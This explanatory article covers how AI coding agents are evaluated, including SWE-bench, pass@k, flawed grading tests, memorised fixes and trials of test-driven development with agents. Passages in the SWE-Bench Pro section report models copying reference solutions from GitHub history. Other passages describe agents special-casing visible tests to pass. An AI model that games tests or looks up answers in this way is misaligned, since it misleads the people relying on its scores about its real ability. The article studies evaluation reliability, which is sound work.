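# Evaluating AI coding agents: what passing tests shows about real engineering performance

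## How is a coding agent tested on a task with a clear end result?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit code and run commands until it decides the task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and working loop. Any score for a coding agent measures the model and harness together, and the harness can greatly affect the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one on the same 300 tasks.

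Most evaluations of coding agents use tasks with a clear end result. The agent receives some software and a request, and it changes the code. A test suite, which is a set of small programs that run the code and report pass or fail, then checks whether the change worked. A single test is often one line that calls a function with a known input and compares the output with the right answer. The result doesn't depend on what the agent says it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked the flight, while the evaluation checks whether the database holds a reservation.

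Judging generated code by running tests became standard fairly recently. In 2021, researchers still mostly compared a program's text with that of a known correct solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that programs written differently can do the same thing, and that a wrong program can look much like a correct one. They wrote 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted an answer as correct if it passed the tests. Their main argument for this method was that human developers already judge code this way. However, each problem asked for one self-contained function, whereas working programmers spend much of the day finding the right place to make a change in a large body of code that other people wrote.

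### The SWE-bench recipe

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds realistic tasks from bugs that developers have already fixed. On GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, a user who finds a bug files a report, called an issue. A developer answers with a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review before it joins the project. Good pull requests also add a test to show that the bug is gone. The issue can then be used as the task, the accepted fix as the reference solution, and the developer's tests to check the agent's code.

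The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the roughly 11,400 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. For each of these, they restored the code as it stood before the fix, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the fix and ran them again. Comparing the two runs identified fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the requested change and must pass after it, and pass-to-pass tests, which pass before the change and must still pass after it. The researchers threw out every candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function that the fix itself had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks.

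The agent receives the old code and the text of the issue, without comments posted after work on the real fix began. It does not see the fix or the new tests. When it stops, the grading software takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the tests, applies the agent's edits and runs the suite. The task counts as solved only if the edits can be applied and every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. There is no partial credit. The median task has a codebase of almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, and its reference solution changes about 15 lines. It has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so the evidence that the bug itself is gone can be weak.

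An invented bug shows the machinery at work. Suppose a project has a function, `parse_duration`, that turns a text such as "1h30m" into minutes, here 90. It splits the text at the letter "h" and expects to find a number on each side. A user reports that `parse_duration("45m")` crashes. The maintainers' fix counts the hours as zero when there is no "h", and it brings a new test:

`assert parse_duration("20m") == 20`

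On the old code this test crashes and after the fix it passes, so it is fail-to-pass. The project already had another test, which passes both before and after:

`assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 90`

That one is pass-to-pass. Here are four changes that an agent might make with only the user's report to go on.

| The agent's change | "20m" gives 20 | "1h30m" gives 90 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
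| Count hours as zero if there is no "h" | pass | pass | solved |
| Ignore everything up to the "h" | pass | fail (gives 30) | not solved |
| Return 45 if the text is exactly "45m" | fail (crashes) | pass | not solved |
| If there is no "h", read the first two characters as minutes | pass | pass | solved |

Ignoring everything up to the "h" fixes the reported crash but breaks durations that used to work. Programmers call this a regression, and pass-to-pass tests exist to catch it. Reading the first two characters passes every test, but the function will still crash on "5m". This is a false pass, which means the tests accept a wrong or incomplete solution. A false fail is the opposite error, where tests reject a correct solution, for instance because they check for an exact error message that wasn't in the report.

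### From 2% to 97%

When SWE-bench came out in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It was hardly working as an agent, because a search program picked out files that seemed relevant and the model wrote its edit without being able to explore the codebase or run anything. Even when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the real fix had changed, it resolved only 4.8%.

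Part of the trouble was the tasks, so in 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them for vague reports and unfair tests. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to drop it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks drawn from those that remained. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have since passed 70% on it, but that figure is now well out of date. The September 2026 leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and several other models above 95% in the same harness.

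Not all of the climb came from better models, because the harnesses and the benchmark also changed. Moving from the full benchmark to the Verified subset alone raised the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, from 16% to 33.2%. OpenAI has since stopped reporting Verified scores because, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), flawed tests remained and models had seen some of the answers in training.

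### What a pass rate counts

The pass rate is the share of tasks that an agent solves. In its simplest form it comes from one run through the benchmark. But a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks three times each:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass |
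| B | pass | pass | fail |
| C | pass | fail | fail |
| D | fail | fail | pass |
| E | fail | fail | fail |

The same fifteen attempts give different scores depending on how they are counted. The first run alone gives 60%, and the second or third alone gives 40%. The average over the three runs is 46.7%. If one success in three tries is enough, the agent has solved four of the five tasks, or 80%. If it must succeed every time, it has solved only task A, or 20%.

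Researchers write success in at least one of *k* tries as pass@*k*, and success in all *k* tries as pass^*k*. To estimate them, they run every task *m* times and count its successes, *s*, and its failures, *f*. If someone then picks *k* of those runs at random, the chances that all of them fail and that all of them succeed are

$$P(\text{all fail})=\frac{f(f-1)\cdots(f-k+1)}{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)},\qquad P(\text{all succeed})=\frac{s(s-1)\cdots(s-k+1)}{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}$$

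Pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, and pass@*k* is the chance that at least one does, both averaged over the tasks. With *k* = 1, both equal the average success rate. With *k* = 2, pass@*k* in the example is 66.7% and pass^*k* is 26.7%.

The gaps are just as wide with real agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several combinations of model and harness on SWE-bench Verified ten times each. One combination averaged 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five tries and 15.5% in all five. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve about 88% of them at least once in five tries and about 0.5% every time. The real figures are much closer together, so the agent must solve some tasks almost always and others almost never, while chance decides the rest.

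Chance still affects an agent's score. Across the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tried, the best and worst single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words, did not eliminate the spread. If a new model beats an old one by two or three points on one run each, the difference may be due to chance. An agent that scores 97% has less room to vary than the strongest agent in that study, which averaged about 64%, but one percentage point is still only five tasks.

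Pass@*k* relies on tests to find a correct answer among the *k* attempts. Chen and colleagues reported that their model solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. A refined version of the model solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to select an answer, but 44.5% when they selected the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability. A user without tests would get a result closer to the lower figure.

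### Tests that steer the work

Programmers used tests to guide their work, as well as to check it, long before coding agents existed. Test-driven development (TDD) is the best-known form. In *Canon TDD*, Beck describes the method he demonstrated to a colleague in 1995. The programmer lists the cases the new code should handle, turns exactly one into a runnable test, and changes the code until that test and all earlier ones pass. The programmer then tidies the code if necessary and takes the next case.

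The steps are usually called red, green and refactor, after the coloured bar in many testing tools. Shore (2005) recommends very small steps. The programmer writes a few lines of test code, checks that the bar turns red, writes a few lines of program code to turn it green, and then tidies up. For the duration bug, the red step would be a test that "45m" gives 45, which fails because the program crashes. The green step would be the smallest repair that makes the test pass. After any refactoring, the programmer might go on to test "2h", which has no minutes. Seeing the test fail first matters because a test that has never failed may be unable to fail. Beck warns against deleting the check so that the test only seems to pass, and against copying the program's own output into the test as the expected answer.

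With an agent in the picture, somebody has to decide who writes the tests. Thoughtworks' *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the software consultancy, describes three arrangements:

- A person writes the tests, or at least the scenarios, and the agent writes code to pass them.
- The agent writes a failing test, and a person checks that it asks for the right behaviour before the agent writes the code.
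- The agent does everything, from the failing test to the finished code.

Thoughtworks calls full delegation by far the most common of these. It also makes a failing test much less meaningful, since nobody but the agent checks why the test failed. If the agent has misunderstood the request, it can write the same misunderstanding into both the test and the code, and the test will then pass. Experiments can test whether the routine produces better software anyway.

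In goal-directed iteration, the agent is given a goal but not the small steps toward it. It repeatedly changes the code and measures the result until it meets the goal. Codex added a command for this, /goal, on April 30, 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, the agent keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or uses up its budget. Claude Code has a command of the same name. After each turn, a separate, smaller model reads the goal and the conversation and judges whether the goal is met, not yet met, or impossible. This second model does not run commands or open files, so it depends on the test results the working agent has displayed. Anthropic advises users to state a measurable end point, the command that will prove it, and anything that must not change, such as the other test files.

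The target can be a benchmark score. In one sample goal from OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex must keep rewriting a set of prompts, rerunning an evaluation after each change, until the score reaches a chosen level.

### Steering and grading

Tests can steer an agent, by giving results it uses to decide what to do next, or grade it, by giving results that count toward its score. The same test can do either or both, and evaluations differ a good deal in how far they separate the two uses.

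SWE-bench mostly separates the tests an agent can run from the tests that grade it. The agent may write its own tests, called self-tests, and may run the ones already in the project. SWE-bench adds the fail-to-pass tests only after the agent has stopped. The separation is incomplete because the pass-to-pass tests come from the project's existing suite, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains, and the agent can often run the older copy as it works. In the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built at the Chinese company Tencent, an agent extends one feature through several stages. Hidden tests run after every stage, and the agent never sees the results.

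In *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents build whole programs and submit them to an online judge, a service that compiles each program, runs it against a test suite and reports faults such as a wrong answer or an exceeded time limit. An agent gets between 2 and 18 submissions, depending on the task, and can use each verdict to repair its program. The same tests determine 80% of the final score. The rest comes from a code review that checks, among other things, whether the program exploits weaknesses in the tests.

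Letting the agent see the tests resembles how students and many professionals work, but it makes a pass weaker evidence. In the duration example, the hidden test on "20m" represents every duration without hours. An agent that has never seen the test has little reason to treat "20m" differently from "25m" or "50m", so a pass is decent evidence that its code handles those as well. An agent that can read the test could also pass by adding a line that returns 20 for exactly "20m". It may still write the general repair, and the visible test may help by clarifying what the report left vague, but a pass doesn't show which of the two it wrote.

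## How often do benchmark tests give the wrong verdict?

False passes raise a score and false fails lower it. To see by how much, let *c* be the share of an agent's solutions that are truly correct. Let *s* be the share of correct solutions that the tests accept, and *f* the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The score is then

$$\text{score} = cs + (1-c)f$$

With perfect tests, *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, so the score equals *c*. Suppose instead that the tests accept 85% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones.

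| Solutions truly correct | Score | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 32% |
| 40% | 40% | 15% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 70% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 85% | 0% |

False passes and false fails cancel out for an agent that is right 40% of the time. The score is too high for weaker agents and too low for stronger ones, so false fails matter more as agents improve. A real gain from 70% to 80% appears as a rise from 62.5% to 70%, and an agent that never makes a mistake scores 85%. The last column shows the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, while *f* is the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept and stays at 10% in every row. Some audits measure the first and others the second.

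The formula is a simplification, because *s* and *f* vary between tasks and between agents. A test that requires one particular function name may reject nearly every correct solution, while another task's test rejects none. An agent that has seen the original fix will use the required name more often. Two agents that are both right 75% of the time can therefore get different scores. If the tests accept 85% of one agent's correct solutions and 95% of the other's, with *f* at 10% for both, they score 66.25% and 73.75%, a gap of 7.5 points.

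### Correct solutions that fail

OpenAI based its decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on an audit it published on February 23, 2026. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable solver. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour missing from the description. The remaining flawed tasks had other faults.

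One overly strict test comes from pylint, a Python code checker that includes a program for drawing diagrams of code. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this happened to put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. If an agent's code draws correct diagrams but the function has a different name, it fails with an import error before the tests check any diagram. This task passed both the original SWE-bench filter and the screening for the Verified subset.

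One test that is too wide comes from sympy, an algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that it misses zero when zero is a valid root. The maintainers' pull request fixed that bug and two others, and extended the function to divisors that aren't prime. The task description covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three bugs. Models often fixed the reported bug but still failed the tests.

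Since 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of the 500 Verified tasks have flaws of this sort. OpenAI did not examine the other 362, so the true share could be higher, though probably not as high as 59.4%, because the audit picked tasks on which a model struggled. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) assumed in a study of maintainers' decisions that Verified had no false fails, but even the lower figure casts doubt on this.

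The most direct proof of a false fail is a correct solution that the tests reject. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such solutions in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built the same way as SWE-bench. Two AI models read every check in the fail-to-pass tests and flagged those that might reject correct work. Coding agents then wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference solution in the flagged detail, and ran the tests on them. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), at least one test rejected a reasonable alternative.

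The models still judged what counted as reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged details without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that neither the issue nor the codebase settled the matter. The 55% may therefore be somewhat high. The pattern across tasks is more robust, and it suggests that a task an agent never solves may look hard only because its tests reject correct fixes. The researchers had a small model attempt each of 512 tasks eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, against 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human annotators' labels for the larger pool those tasks came from show a smaller but still wide gap, 61% against 21%.

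### Wrong solutions that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false passes, which an audit that starts from failures is unlikely to find. They collected 11,041 patches, or sets of code edits, from the 30 agents ranked highest at the end of 2025. Every patch had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They then had GPT-5 write additional tests in two rounds. In the first, it wrote tests for lines of code that the reference solution affects but the original tests never run. In the second, it wrote faulty fixes that still passed, along with a new test to catch each one.

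The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. If the stronger tests are correct, that agent got 37.8% of all tasks wrong, and the original tests accepted its wrong patches on 16.6% of all tasks. *f* is therefore about 44% (16.6/37.8), far above the 10% in the worked example. A likely reason is that a good agent runs the existing tests as it works, so its remaining errors are seldom crude and tend to be ones a thin test suite misses. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but not the edge cases.

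The stronger tests are also imperfect, however. For 53 of the 500 tasks, they at first required details specific to the reference solution, the same fault OpenAI had found in the original tests. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and corrected these tests. With the 53 tasks excluded, the stronger tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. One task concerns how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches that skip this step passed the original test, which used only a text password, but fail the new test, which uses a number. A careful programmer would probably handle that case, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, is only to change how Django passes the password.

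Zhang and colleagues used a narrower definition and found even more errors. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if both AI models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed that it had broken something, by giving the same output on the old code and the reference solution but a different output on the patch. By that rule, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong, and another 37.3% remained undecided. Two researchers checked the same 15 patches from those judged wrong; one agreed with the verdict on 10 and the other on 12. All the patches came from a small model, and a stronger agent might break less.

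On SWE-bench Verified, the two kinds of error look similar in size. At least 16.4% of the tasks have flaws that cause correct work to be rejected, and the leading agent's score fell by 16.6 points under the stronger tests. A score of 78.8% might have been about right overall even if the tests gave the wrong verdict on many individual tasks.

### Fixes that models remember

SWE-bench's projects are popular and public, so their bug reports and fixes are likely to be in models' training data, a problem researchers call contamination. To test for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each Verified task. GPT-5 had the description, the fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had learned about the task. A separate judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact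 wording from the description, for some tasks. In one case, given only the task's identifier and a fragment of its description, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote out the line the developers had added.

Memory helps most where the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had thought almost impossible. One requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which isn't an explicit requirement in the description. The model's written reasoning included the recalled detail that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

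This helps explain how a score can exceed the share of sound tasks. If the 82 flawed tasks were truly impossible, no agent could score more than 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 has scored 97.0%, so it failed about 15 tasks. Even if all of those were flawed, it passed at least 67 of the 82. The score alone doesn't show whether it remembered the missing details or worked them out from the project's conventions, which is possible because a strict test rejects many correct solutions but not all of them.

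Training on such tasks can also reward a model for the wrong thing. In one SWE-Gym task, the model has to add a warning for programmers who use an outdated feature. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the original developers' exact sentence. Zhang and colleagues describe a batch of eight attempts, all of which added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed on the wording alone. The researchers also trained one copy of a small model on audited tasks and another on an equally large and difficult set of original tasks. The copy trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified.

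A model may be able to recite a fix without having relied on it. To test for reliance, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Schrödinger's Code Repository*) disguised the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, shuffled the order of the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, all without changing what the programs do. A Django class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The success rates of four models on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not lower the success rate on tasks from after the models' release, so the drop wasn't simply due to the disguise making the work harder.

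The agents used more than four fifths of their extra steps in the disguised projects to explore the code. So part of what they had lost was familiarity with the code rather than knowledge of the answer. A developer who has worked on Django for years has the same real advantage, but it does not carry over to a company's private codebase. The four models were mostly small or inexpensive, so the drop may be a different size for the strongest agents.

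### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its designers had tried to prevent both problems. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people wrote the requirements for each task and checked the tests. The public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Scale expected this to deter AI companies from training on those projects. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from an initial 23.3% to 80.3% eight months later.

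On July 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Codex agents then investigated each one several times, running the tests and studying the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, forming a view before seeing the automated analysis. They marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

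Neither count includes faults that the filter missed. However, reviewers who know that a filter has flagged a task may be more inclined to find fault with it.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes Scale's later review of the same benchmark, gives examples of three of them.

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the instructions never gave, as in the pylint case.
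- Underspecified prompts leave out something that the hidden tests require. One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, agents fell back on its folder name and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests. In one task the instructions said that a function would receive one type of object, and the test gave it another.
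- Low-coverage tests leave part of the work unchecked. One task asked for a cache, which stores results for later use, and its tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong. A cache that never stored anything would have passed.

Low-coverage tests can pass incorrect work and so raise a score, but they don't explain all of the best model's 80.3%. The Codex agents put 4.1% of the tasks in this group, and the engineers put 9.4%. An agent that passed all of these tasks and every sound task would score 76.7% by the agents' count of flaws and 75.3% by the engineers'. The best model must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests or instructions could cause correct work to fail, at least 26 by the agents' count or 36 by the engineers'.

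The agent could have inferred the missing details or remembered them, although OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorised fixes in Pro than in Verified. Some agents looked up the answer instead. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 make up almost 16% of the benchmark.

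In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's audit, the company Datacurve estimated that Pro's tests produced 8% false passes and 25% false fails. It published these estimates to introduce its own benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in the result, although Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* lists the new benchmark under an open licence. VentureBeat gives the rates as 8.5% and 24%, against 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten combinations of model and settings three times on each task, and asked a language model to judge whether the code solved the problem.

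That makes 900 runs per benchmark but only 30 tasks, so a few badly flawed tasks could change the result substantially. The denominator of the percentages is also unclear. VentureBeat presents them as the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept and the share of correct solutions that they reject. If so, a perfect agent would score 76%, less than the best model had reached by July. Datacurve's own wording could equally mean shares of all runs. Under either reading, Datacurve's figure for false fails is well above its figure for false passes, which matches the direction of OpenAI's estimate.

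Scale responded in October 2026 with a revised benchmark. Dan and colleagues had AI agents look for defects in all 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging what the agents flagged. The engineers rejected the complaint in 45 of the 200 flagged tasks. They dropped tasks with faulty tests and corrected faulty instructions. For each corrected task, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor its solution then had to pass the hidden tests using only the new instructions. Under the revised rules, agents also have no internet access, and every submission is graded in a fresh copy of the project.

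The team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the benchmark. This total doesn't measure how many verdicts were wrong. For 223 of the tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that run the grading, often to stop irrelevant tests from running. The most common fault in the tasks themselves was a requirement missing from the instructions, which affected 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark.

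On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems scores 87.2%. No earlier set-up had solved the `.app` task, but all five systems the team tried on it succeeded once the instructions said to remove `.app` from the folder name. The comparison with 80.3% mixes several changes, including newer models and the removal of faulty tasks, but it suggests that faults in the benchmark caused many of the last failures on the old version. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised fixes in training, because all the fixes are older than the models.

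False passes are the bigger reason to doubt the 99.4% figure. The engineers wrote almost no new tests, and they dropped only the 33 tasks, under 5% of the original benchmark, whose existing tests they judged too weak. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of the original Pro tasks, the agents' scores on those tasks fell by an average of 16.5 points.

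## Does test-driven development make an agent's software better?

Studies of human programmers give some reason to expect that test-driven development (TDD) improves an agent's software. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) cites one study of four teams at IBM and Microsoft, where TDD cut the number of defects for a given amount of code by up to 90% and lengthened development by up to 35%. In another, 24 professional engineers worked either with or without TDD. The TDD group's programs did 18% better on an independent set of tests and took 16% longer to write.

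The extra time test-driven development takes matters less when an agent writes the code. But writing a test first requires deciding what the software should do, and a human programmer often knows more about that than any written request contains, while an agent usually has only the request. The results therefore depend heavily on where the tests come from, and they look best when someone other than the agent supplies them.

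### Tests from outside the agent

TDFlow is a harness built for this situation. It starts from a set of failing tests and divides the repair among several agents with narrow jobs:

1. A patch writer reads the issue, the failing tests and their error messages, explores the codebase and proposes a patch. It can view files but can't edit them or run commands.
2. If the patch doesn't fit the files it is meant to change, a patch fixer corrects its placement and leaves the new code alone.
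3. The harness runs all the tests. For each failure, a debugging agent steps through the program and reports on the cause.
4. The patch writer receives its failed patches with these reports and writes a new patch for the original code.

The loop runs up to ten times. If no patch passes every test, TDFlow submits the one that passes the most new tests without breaking old ones.

In October 2025, Han and colleagues ran TDFlow with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. Given the human-written fail-to-pass tests that agents normally never see, it solved 94.3% of the tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to write the tests from the issue instead, TDFlow solved 68.0%, and the cost per task rose from $1.01 to $4.12. Han and colleagues conclude that models can already repair code about as well as people, and that the hard part is writing a test that reproduces the bug. On tasks where every model-written test failed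 before the reference fix and passed after it, TDFlow solved 93.3%, close to its rate with human-written tests.

The conclusion is plausible, but the 26-point gap probably overstates it. The human-written tests were also the grading tests, so an agent that could read them learned details missing from the issue, such as the function name in the pylint task, which it could not have learned by writing better tests. The 93.3% comes from tasks the model could test properly, which were probably the easier ones. TDFlow also could not run 45 of the 500 tasks. If the 94.3% is a share of the other 455, counting the missing tasks as failures would lower it to about 86%. Agents have since scored higher without seeing the hidden tests, although they may have memorized some of the fixes.

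Web applications need a different kind of test, because a program can run without errors while its "Buy" button does nothing. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes TDDev, a system that tests applications through a browser. A model first turns a short request, such as one for a shopping website, into acceptance tests. Each test specifies a feature, the steps a user would take and what should then appear on the page. The user can check these tests before coding starts.

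TDDev launches what the coding agent has built, and a testing agent works through the steps in a real browser. The testing agent chooses each action by looking at the current page, because nobody can know in advance where the coding agent will put a button or how it will label it. If a test fails, the coding agent gets a report it can act on, for instance that the login page has email and password fields but no submit button.

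Liang and colleagues compared four ways of working on 20 applications:

| Protocol | How the agent works |
|---|---|
| Incremental | Builds one feature at a time. TDDev tests it along with all earlier features, and the agent makes repairs before moving on. |
| Whole-project | Builds the entire application. TDDev then runs every test, and the agent repairs all the failures together. |
| Agentic | Has the tools for launching and testing the application, and decides when to use them. |
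| Baseline | Has none of these tools. |

With sufficiently capable models, test-driven development (TDD) raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points over the baseline. A weaker model gave unreliable feedback when it did the testing, but it benefited from TDD when a stronger model did the testing instead. The agentic protocol worked best with highly capable models, while the whole-project protocol usually gave the most improvement for its cost.

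These gains are large, but the order of the steps may have little to do with them. The baseline agent had no browser tests and no reports to guide repairs, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the tests, the reports and the order of the steps. In the whole-project protocol, the agent finishes a complete application before any test runs, a much larger step than those Beck describes. The incremental protocol comes closest to Beck's small steps, but it wasn't the best choice for the strongest models. Reliable information about what was broken clearly helped.

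### Agents that write their own tests

An agent told to "use TDD" usually has to invent the tests as well as the code. In September 2026, the programmer Dan Luu tested whether the instruction helps. He had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, write software for the Zstd compression format in Rust. In most of the 30 conditions, the agent received a short addition to its instructions, such as "Use test-driven development". In the default condition, it received no advice about testing. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted how many of the resulting programs passed every hidden test.

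Agents instructed to use TDD wrote twice as many tests as the default agents. In 67 of 160 TDD runs, they had at least one failing test before writing much of the program, which happened in none of the 160 default runs. But fewer of the TDD agents' programs passed all the hidden tests. TDD also did poorly in a second trial, based on the specification of the email protocol IMAP.

Luu warns against reading much into the exact order of the conditions. The "Make no mistakes" condition, which he included as a joke, scored slightly above the default, presumably by chance. His trial is good evidence that the TDD instruction brought no large benefit, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

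Some of the agents' mistakes show how a program can have many tests and still be wrong. A Zstd decompressor has to read certain strings of bits backwards, and agents often got the order wrong. In a simplified version, the function `read_backwards` should reverse its input, but the agent writes it to return the input unchanged.

| Test input | Right answer | Faulty function returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
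| 1001 | 1001 | 1001 | pass |
| 1101 | 1011 | 1101 | fail |

A test that uses 1001 can never catch this bug, because 1001 is a palindrome. TDD's usual safeguard, seeing the test fail first, doesn't help either. The test fails while the function is missing and passes once the faulty version exists, as TDD expects, but this shows the agent only that the test can detect a missing function.

In one of Luu's runs, the agent identified bit order as a risk, worked out the expected behaviour separately and audited its code, but still got the order wrong. Its test input was a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. Agents in the TDD condition made a similar mistake with a feature that divides the compressed data into four streams. They often tested it with four identical streams, which can hide errors that mix up the streams, and they failed the hidden test for this feature more often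 than agents without the TDD instruction.

### Testing the tests

Mutation testing is a way to find tests like these. A tool makes many small, deliberate changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus or deleting a step. Each changed copy is called a mutant. The tool runs the test suite on every mutant, and a good suite should fail on most of them. The mutation score is the share it catches:

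$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{\text{mutants that make at least one test fail}}{\text{all mutants tried}}$$

Suppose the tool takes a correct version of `read_backwards` and deletes the reversal. The test on 1001 still passes, so the mutant survives, and the programmer learns that the test needs a less symmetrical input. People can also do this by hand. The developer in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) recreated particular failures to see whether the corresponding tests would catch them, and explained, "I don't trust a test just because it passes."

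However, mutation testing measures how closely the tests hold a program to its present behaviour, so a high score doesn't show that the program is right. If the agent forgot the reversal, the tool has no reversal to delete. And if a test expects a wrong answer that the program gives, most changes to that part of the program will make the test fail, which raises the score.

Birgitta Böckeler used mutation scores in a 2026 experiment for Thoughtworks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three Python programs of different sizes from scratch, sometimes with TDD instructions and sometimes without. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the results without knowing how Sonnet had produced them. Each of the five rounds compared two programs written with TDD and two without, and one round also included two written test-first but without TDD's small steps.

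A program written without TDD came first in four of the five rounds. The mutation scores overlapped, at 77% to 94% with TDD and 84% to 92% without. With TDD, the model read and wrote 8.5 times as many tokens (pieces of text) on the small task, 3.0 times as many on the medium one and 4.9 times as many on the large one. The price difference would be smaller, because the count includes text that the model reread from a cheap cache at every step.

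Böckeler stresses that the samples are small. Three of the five rounds used the medium task and reused the same two non-TDD programs, so there were only six different programs without TDD. The judge preferred one of those two programs in the first round and the other in the next two rounds. The rankings are therefore too unreliable to show that TDD makes programs worse, though they show no sign of a benefit that would justify the extra tokens.

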